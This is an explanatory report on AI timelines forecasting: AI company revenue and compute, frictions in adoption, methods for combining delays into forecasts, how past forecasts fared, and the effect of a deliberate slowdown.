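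The two companies lose money for different reasons. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but a loss in the third. According to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. A company short of customers wouldn't normally pay extra to get chips quickly, so scarce compute seems a more likely cause of the loss than slow adoption. OpenAI's operating loss, by contrast, was larger than its revenue.

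Erdil saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase in revenue per chip before AI automates the whole economy. Over the year to the third quarter, the two companies' combined revenue grew about fivefold, while the world's stock of AI compute grew about 2.6-fold. Part of the difference comes from the companies using a larger share of the world's chips, but revenue per chip has probably risen too. That would mean either that AI labour is becoming more valuable or that more of the chips are being used for paid work.

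### How a fall in sales would reach the chips

AI companies could keep buying chips for a while after a fall in sales because they have large reserves of investors' money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. If its revenue halved and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter and could keep operating for around four years.

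That calculation is too optimistic because Anthropic's costs are due to rise. It has signed commitments worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. They equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although Rijo notes that the payments are spread over roughly two decades. If sales don't grow, Anthropic could pay for its early commitments from savings but would struggle to sign more.

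OpenAI is more exposed. If its revenue halved and its costs did not fall, its operating loss would be about $16 billion a quarter, which investors would have to cover. They still seem willing to fund the company, which is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But investors pay that price because they expect far more revenue later, so a disappointing year could reduce funding by much more than the lost sales.

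Weak sales would therefore delay capabilities mainly by reducing investors' confidence, and the delay would take time to appear because companies have already ordered many of the chips that will arrive over the next year or two. A loss of confidence in 2027 would mostly reduce the chips arriving from 2028 onwards. If it halved compute growth from then on, a one-year time horizon would arrive between seven months and a little over two years later, as in the slowdown modelled earlier. That delay is much shorter than the difference between Erdil's 8-year and 20-year forecasts.

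In the short run, a fall in sales could speed up research. An AI company that loses customers still has the chips it was using to serve them, at least until its contracts for those chips end. It could use them to run more experiments or more AI systems that do research.

### Research that needs no customers

AI used inside an AI company avoids most deployment friction. The staff want to use it, they own the code it works on, and nobody has to approve a sale or rewrite a regulation first. The company benefits by building better models, so it can gain from a system it never releases.

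Anthropic's plans depend on using AI to improve AI. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company warns that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz thinks the filing makes such self-improvement the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic is telling investors it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this.

Internal research only partly escapes commercial pressure, because it uses chips that the company could otherwise sell access to. At OpenAI, investors pay for much of this research, and they will keep doing so only while they expect revenue to follow. An AI company can therefore reach a capability well before a market for it exists, as long as investors still expect that market to develop.

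Erdil also doubts that AI research is much easier to automate than remote work in general, because a researcher's job is messy in ways that coding tests leave out. Since he thinks that compute and real-world data limit research too, he doesn't expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI has automated much of the economy. He sees only about a 10% chance that, at some point over the decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while compute no more than doubles.

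METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicts the first of those expectations. If METR is right that the pace of progress there roughly doubled, mostly because of AI labour, then a substantial acceleration has come long before broad automation. The assessment doesn't contradict the second expectation, because a doubling is much smaller than a tenfold increase.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are probably the best-known proponents of the view that AI will spread slowly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that its transformative effects will take decades. They don't think AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which both men reviewed in draft, sets out the four steps they expect each advance to pass through:

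- invention, such as a new way to train models
- innovation, which turns the invention into a product for a real use
- adoption, when people and firms choose to use the product
- diffusion, when firms and governments change their processes, structures, laws and norms to suit it.

If developers learn from each round of use what to invent next, slow adoption delays capabilities even when money is plentiful. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop because engineers had to test each version on real roads. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in about three hours.

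Whether the loop holds back AI in general depends on how much work resembles driving rather than chess. Software engineering and mathematics are closer to chess because a computer can check many of the results, while law and management are closer to driving. Much of what an office worker needs to know is a trade secret or exists only in colleagues' heads, so developers can't easily train on it. Second Thoughts gives the opposing view that a system good enough at coding might acquire general skills that transfer to other work. The growth in time horizons supports Narayanan and Kapoor's critics on coding, but it is little evidence about work where a computer can't check the results.

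Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is easier to judge. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals with that experience would reasonably test the next tool for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024. That was faster adoption than for personal computers, which reached 20% in three years, but a computer was a much bigger purchase than a chatbot subscription. Those adults also used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

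Part of their argument is about what people should do. They want firms and regulators to keep people in control of AI systems, partly for safety, and they expect liability and market pressure to encourage this too. Someone who accepts every fact in the essay could still expect faster change if they think firms will give up human control when doing so saves enough money.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

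The usual precedent for slow diffusion is factory electrification, which Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

The delay had more to do with the design of factories than with the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built upwards to keep machines close to the shaft. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, in a cheaper single-storey building. But that usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted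 to do so while the old one still made money.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how such a period appears in economic statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who produce $10 million of goods a year, and it asks ten of them to redesign its processes around a new technology. Output falls to $9 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity falls 10%. The ten people are producing something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count a better process as output. Later all 100 go back to making goods and produce $12 million, so measured productivity rises above its original level, tracing a J shape over time.

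Because of the J-curve, flat productivity figures are only weak evidence against a large eventual effect. They don't support one either, since a useless technology that firms spent years trying to adopt would produce the same dip. The figures are also imprecise. Brookings, a US think tank, noted in a March 2026 briefing that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs for March 2025 by almost 900,000. Counting fewer workers for the same output raises measured productivity, and this revision of about half a percent could easily be larger than AI's effect so far.

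### Wide but shallow use

US Census data from February 2026 suggest that about 17.5% of businesses had used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks. Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they use different questions and sample larger firms. One survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, cited by Brookings, found that around 70% of firms actively used AI. But the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and about 90% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though most expected one over the next three.

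These surveys predate most of the 2026 models, so current use is probably higher. Still, AI revenue grew very fast from a small base of users, and Anthropic's figures show how that can happen. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. These customers account for most of the company's growth, and about 250 of them each paid more than $10 million over twelve months.

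Most firms do almost nothing with AI, which delays its economic effects. But AI companies don't need those firms' money yet to keep advancing capabilities, because a few thousand heavy users can pay for a great many chips. They will need it later if sales are to keep growing, since heavy users can't keep raising their spending ninefold.

Cases from 2026 suggest that adoption is fastest where the AI does nearly all the work and someone can easily check the result. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the software engineer Jarred Sumner describes translating about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. In both projects, a single company owned the code and could decide to replace it.

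Call centres have changed more slowly, even though answering customers was one of the first uses of chatbots. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Brookings cites a field study in which an early AI tool let support staff resolve 15% more issues per hour. With that gain at every call centre and no change in demand, they would have needed about 13% fewer workers. So either adoption is incomplete or cheaper service has increased demand, and we can't tell which from employment figures alone.

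Drug development is slower still. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A much more capable model released tomorrow may shorten the search for the next drug, but it would barely change rentosertib's approval date, because doctors would still have to recruit patients and wait to see whether their lungs deteriorate.

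### Growth forecasts that barely moved

Economists mostly expect AI to follow the slower pattern. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47.4% chance to the moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can do almost any freelance coding job that takes an expert five days, and 14% to the rapid one. Their median forecast for US growth was nevertheless 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with 2.4% over the five years to 2025.

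The economists expect something to raise growth above what government and private forecasters typically forecast, which is 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. A median also doesn't show unlikely extremes. An economist who expected 10% growth in the rapid scenario, but gave that scenario only a 14% chance, could still reasonably give a median close to the historical trend.

Assuming the rapid scenario, economists expect 3.3% growth in 2025–2029, though much of that period comes before the capabilities exist. For 2045–2049, at least 14 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, they expect 3.5%. If adoption took ten years and then produced a boom, the boom should be visible by then. The median economist must be assuming either a lag like that of electrification, which would put the boom around 2070, or a much smaller boom. Under the same scenario, AI experts expect 5.3%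 growth in the late 2040s.

The economists' written reasons support both readings. Karger and colleagues found that some cited the decades it took electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity after they spread. Others thought human labour would remain a bottleneck in some sectors, or that power plants, chip supply and data-centre construction would limit growth. Several gave a reason unrelated to delay, doubting that a developed economy could ever sustain double-digit growth because none has. Their forecasts also had a wide 80% range, from 1% to 7% growth in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario.

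Annual growth of 3.5% would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. That effect is hardly comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so on the median economist's view, AI could be capable of transforming the economy many decades before it does so, if it ever does.

### Agents that fit themselves to the job

Past technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI agents that can work like staff. Second Thoughts suggests that a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. An agent can use the same email, documents and software as the person it replaces. It can also do part of the work of adapting the firm, such as writing code to connect old systems and cleaning up the data they hold, whereas a motor couldn't redesign a factory.

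This reply is convincing for much of the work of adoption. Integration is mostly office and programming work, which agents do best. Brookings notes that many small firms in the US and Britain consider AI "not applicable" to their business, and an agent that a manager can instruct like a new employee would make it much easier for these firms to find uses. If agents keep improving at their current pace, adoption of AI in software, finance and consulting could plausibly take a few years, compared with forty for electrification.

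But a cheaper agent doesn't remove the parts of a job that people have to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an increasing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking what it has done. This work limits how much faster the whole job can get, just as work other than coding does for AI researchers. If specifying and checking take a quarter of the time the whole job used to take, the job can be done at most four times as fast. If they take 5%, the limit is twenty times. More reliable AI lowers that share when it lets people check less, but a law that requires a doctor's signature, or an insurer that won't cover unsupervised AI, keeps the share high however reliable the AI is.

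Competition could weaken these limits. Second Thoughts points out that startups, or countries with little regulation, might adopt AI early and take business from more cautious rivals, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. This seems likely in industries that a new firm can enter with a few people and many AI agents. It is much less likely in hospitals, banks or power supply, where a newcomer needs a licence and expensive equipment. Early adopters would therefore probably widen the differences between industries before they sped up the economy as a whole.

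Agents also need chips, and a shortage would delay adoption even among firms eager to adopt them. Erdil estimates the computing power of all human brains at roughly $10^{25}$ operations a second, about 2,500 times that of all Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will take about eight years from then to match that figure, and longer if growth slows around 2030 as expected. The comparison is very rough, because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and replacing remote workers would take much less computing power than replacing everyone. But if AI able to do any remote job appeared in 2028, there probably wouldn't be enough chips to run it in every remote job. AI companies would be using many of the chips for their own research, and employers would have to outbid them for the rest.

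## How are the delays combined in one forecast, and how have such forecasts fared?

Forecasters combine these delays in two main ways. Some list everything that has to go right by a certain date and multiply the probabilities. Others simulate compute, research labour and automation over time to see when AI reaches the milestone. Multiplying can count the same obstacle several times, so it tends to put the milestone too late, while simulations tend to put it too early because they leave out any obstacle that nobody has written an equation for.

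### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give a thorough example of multiplying probabilities. They wrote it for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK.

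They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. It must also be widely used by 2043, so their forecast is closer to an effects date than to a capability date. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last two columns show how much the result changes if every failure is less likely than they estimate.

| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | Running product | Failure a quarter less likely | Failure half as likely |
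|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 55% | 70% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 37% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 70% | 80% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% | 59.5% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | 77.5% | 85% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% | 92.5% | 95% |
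| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | 77.5% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% | 92.5% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% | 96.25% | 97.5% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | | **2.9%** | **12%** |

The cost step lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second, and they are 80% sure that the number AGI needs will be within a factor of 10,000 of that. They think brains are about 100,000 times as cost-efficient as 2023 hardware, and they expect hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years.

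Erdil's figure for all human brains, by contrast, works out at about $10^{15}$ operations a second per person. Someone who trusted this lower figure could reasonably give the cost step a 90% chance, but the product of all the steps' probabilities would still be 2.2%. Raising that chance to 100% would bring the product only to 2.5%.

Smaller changes to every step at once have a much larger effect. Halving each step's chance of failure raises the final probability thirtyfold, to within the range the judges gave. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low number, and they discuss whether their own estimate is unfairly low for this reason.

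### Steps that succeed together

Multiplication is valid even when the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability really is conditional on the steps before it:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A)$$

People find it hard to condition each step's probability on the success of the earlier steps. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each of the five technical steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 55%, and multiplying the five averages gives 5%. The true chance of clearing all five is 30%, because the steps mostly succeed together in the easy case. A forecaster who conditioned correctly would give the first step 55%, the second 77% and the fifth almost 90%.

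Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did condition their probabilities. They assume that a world on track for AGI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and that it already has very cheap chips. They also point out that conditioning can lower a probability. A country that expects a rival's AGI to destroy its export market and military power might start a war, so they rate war as more likely in a world close to AGI. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't show that their adjustments were large enough. For instance, low running costs imply that each AI worker needs few chips, which makes it much easier to build enough chips.

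A different objection is that AI might get around an obstacle. If a step succeeds with probability $p$, and some alternative works with probability $q$ when it fails, the chance of getting past it is

$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

With $q$ at 50%, every chance of failure halves, which gives the 12% in the last column. There is a plausible way around slow learning, because an AI that takes years to learn a job has to learn it only once if its developer can copy the result. Robots matter only because the definition requires them, since AI that did all office work but no plumbing would still transform the economy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept their steps generic to allow for different routes, except that they assumed AGI will run on conventional chips from expensive factories, which still looks like a safe assumption.

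### Wars and depressions

Multiplying probabilities has the advantage of making forecasters put a number on shocks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that severe depressions happen about once every 200 years, which gives a 10% chance of one in 20 years. If half of them would delay AGI past 2043, the chance of derailment is 5%. They put the chance of derailment by war at 30%, largely because China might invade Taiwan. Even without a wider war, they expect the resulting sanctions to stop most of the world's production of AI chips.

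The weakness of this approach is that a shock usually delays AI without preventing it. A war that set chip production back five years would make no difference to a 2043 deadline if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2035. The chance of a shock also grows with the length of the forecast. A 30% chance of war over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 1.8% a year, so war would reduce the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 by only about 2% of its value, but the probability for 2040 by about a fifth. The authors expect the risk to rise as AGI gets closer, which would make the 2027 reduction too low. Forecasters with long timelines therefore have much more reason to worry about shocks than those with short ones.

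### Simulating the research

The AI Futures Model takes the other approach. It starts from the present and repeats a cycle of calculations:

1. Projected hardware growth gives the compute available for training and experiments.
2. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as AI becomes more capable.
3. Coding labour, experiment compute and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments, determine how fast algorithms improve.
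4. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the next AI more capable and so increases the labour in step 2.

In the simulation, a milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the level that milestone requires. Nobody knows the right settings, so the forecasters run the simulation many times with different ones, which gives a range of dates. A chip shortage reduces both training and experiments, so the simulation doesn't need a separate probability for "enough chips". Forecasters can also use it to see what happens if an obstacle only slows progress, which they can't do with a list of steps that has a single deadline.

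The August 2026 version added the time it takes to train a model. A company benefits from a better algorithm only after training a new model with it, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that accounting for this delay made very fast acceleration less likely.

### What coding speed-up and revenue added

The hardest setting to choose is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version of the model based it on time horizons, although nobody knows which horizon corresponds to replacing a company's programmers. The August version added two alternatives, coding speed-up and revenue.

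Coding speed-up, or "uplift", is how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1. If the uplift is $u_0$ now, an Automated Coder corresponds to $u_1$, and the excess doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$t = d \log_2\frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put uplift at 2x in August 2026, the doubling time at five months and the level needed at 20x. Reaching that level would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

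| Setting | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Level needed is 32x | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | Spring 2030 |

The range from 1.04x to 1.2x comes from a METR study, which METR thinks understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. Even using 1.04x, which makes AI's present benefit 25 times smaller, delays the forecast date by only about two years. If growth really is exponential, errors about the present therefore change the simple model's forecast much less than they would change a forecast made by multiplication.

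The revenue method relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters assume slower revenue growth of between 5x and 7x a year and extend the relationship to the revenue they think an Automated Coder would bring in. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on how quickly customers adopt AI and how much compute is left to serve them, so a delay in adoption could look like a delay in capability.

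Kokotajlo found that forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and took this as a reason to be more confident. The agreement is reassuring because he chose the settings before working out the results. But he chose all the settings himself, and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would affect every date.

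His colleagues used the same model and reached quite different forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

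Part of the difference comes from adjustments that the forecasters make by hand after running the simulation, because the model leaves out many of the frictions. Lifland added time for a possible shortage of training data and for mistakes nobody has found yet. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he still thinks his own date of 2030 was better. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

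### From 2027 to 2029 and back

The group's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: November 2027 |
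| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

Forecasts differ in which milestone they date and in whether they give the most likely year or the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario built around the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median comes after its most likely year, so Kokotajlo and colleagues' later dates were a smaller revision than they seemed.

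*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than AI Futures Project's earlier model had, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Evidence from programmers also suggested a smaller speedup. The group explains that it had set its original estimate of uplift, the speedup from using AI, before METR published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. By late 2025, uplift was only about where the group had thought it was at the start of the year.

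By the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved more than a year earlier, after METR's unexpectedly long time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The August revision was smaller and came mostly from the new methods and comparing events with the 2025 scenario. Progress seemed to be running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

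That average combined very different results. Second Thoughts had objected to an earlier grade of 65% because it depended mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue was at 80% and later exceeded the prediction.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to reverse their view of how much AI helps with research. They put the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI there five months ahead of the scenario. The group's changing view of how much AI speeds up research before full automation therefore explains much of the delay in its forecast in 2025 and most of the forecast's return to 2027. The group forecast SAR in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

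It is harder to know how much to trust the new dates. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x acceleration by November. The group then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and these had a median date for SAR of February 2027. This is reasonable if the model is sound and an unlikely setting turned out to be true. But such a surprising result may also mean that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations could predict later progress poorly. The group looked for errors in the model and says it couldn't reach strong conclusions.

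They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave July or September 2027 based on research taste, late 2027 based on the share of Anthropic's research that AI does, and mid-2028 based on staff reports of their own speed-up. These dates are later than February but still close together, but they rely heavily on a few months of data from one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR considered important.

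### Who underestimated AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own, and he was more bullish than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

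| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | Most panellists: 3 hours | Reached that spring |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
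| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's scoring probably slightly exaggerates the general tendency to forecast too low. By October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but most forecasts that were too high had not yet failed. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies may be one of these. But the timing can't explain misses as large as those in mathematics, where he had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

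He blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. He assumed that the faster trend after 2024 would partly revert to the old one, and he misread benchmark scores, which tend to rise by equal multiples at first. Going from 2% to 4% therefore takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found similar caution in the spring of 2026. When its survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's result for Mythos came close to 3.4 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

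Forecasts of AGI have been moving earlier for years. In October 2022, superforecasters gave AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which also notes that there is little evidence their skill extends to technical subjects. The median forecast on Metaculus put AGI 50 years away in 2020, but by December 2024 it had moved to 2031, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. So many revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters were underreacting to new evidence and could have made some of the revisions sooner.

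### November's revisions and the case against them

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026).

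Patel was persuaded mainly by mathematics. AI systems have solved hundreds of important open problems by trying persistently and connecting ideas from different fields, even though they show little sign of asking deep new questions. He argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't need new theory. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, combined existing ideas. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. One important difference from mathematics is that checking a new training method can take a lot of scarce compute, while checking a proof takes little.

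In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of these revisions but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, gives a more detailed rebuttal in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He mainly argues that METR studied only AI research, which many people with long timelines already accepted AI might automate. They expect the delay to come between SAR and TED-AI, because AI would need data from other kinds of work, and this data is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on this, so it shouldn't change their minds about TED-AI. This seems right, and it makes the 35–65% forecast considerably weaker than the forecast for SAR.

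Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in *experiment* compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli estimates that experiment compute at twice its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24x. METR measured a 1.9x speed-up, so about 1.5x would remain to be explained. He expects compute to matter as much as AI labour, which would require each to contribute about 1.4x. By the same formula, experiment compute would then have to be nearly three times its trend, which is possible but a lot to assume without data.

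His third argument concerns the staff's own reports. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their speed-up as high as 12x. Tadepalli works out what even 7x would imply. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour seven times as fast is worth as much as multiplying experiment compute by

$$7^{0.55/0.45} \approx 10.8$$

so Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so AI's total contribution must be larger, but it is still strong evidence against 7x.

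Finally, Google DeepMind seems to have caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models, although its results on research automation look weaker than those METR describes at Anthropic. Catching up should have been difficult if AI labour were already the deciding factor. But Anthropic may still be well ahead with models it hasn't released, so this is the least conclusive of Tadepalli's arguments.

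### Were the forecasters who stressed frictions wrong?

Many forecasters who expected capabilities to arrive slowly have been wrong about the past two years, especially in mathematics and programming. They also somewhat underestimated early adoption, since revenue and workplace use of AI both grew faster than most of the panel expected.

They have been right so far that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment, but this is weak evidence for their theory because most other forecasters predicted the same. Todd, who expected rapid progress, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. The two sides disagree about what happens once AI can do most office work, which it can't do yet.

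Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast can't fail before 2043 unless transformative AGI arrives first. They expected stunning progress and wrote that even superhuman AI wouldn't count if it were expensive. The record makes their two software steps look too pessimistic. If we treat both steps as certain and raise the probability of the cost step to 90%, their remaining estimates give about a 9% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The remaining constraints are all frictions: robots, chip and power supply, regulation and shocks. Dropping the need for robots raises the chance to 16%.

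Someone can accept most of what the sceptics say about current AI and still expect rapid change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity at work, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar jobs. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks automated research will supply the missing abilities.

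Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast less. In early 2025 his median for automating all remote work was about 20 years away, and in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) his median for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, compared with more than 50% for Kokotajlo, and both consider that gap fairly small. Their forecasts for 2027 are much easier to tell apart, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

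## How far would a deliberate slowdown move the date?

Many of the earliest dates forecast for advanced AI, such as Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), assume that nobody decides to slow down. The trends that forecasters extend already reflect some slow chip deliveries and cautious customers, but they are of little use for predicting limits that companies or governments might choose to impose. Such limits may never come, or they may start abruptly and last until somebody lifts them. Forecasters therefore have to account for policy separately, by estimating how likely a slowdown is and how long it would delay advanced AI.

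The best-known call for a slowdown had no obvious effect on the date. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to step in if companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July, and Google announced Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, in December.

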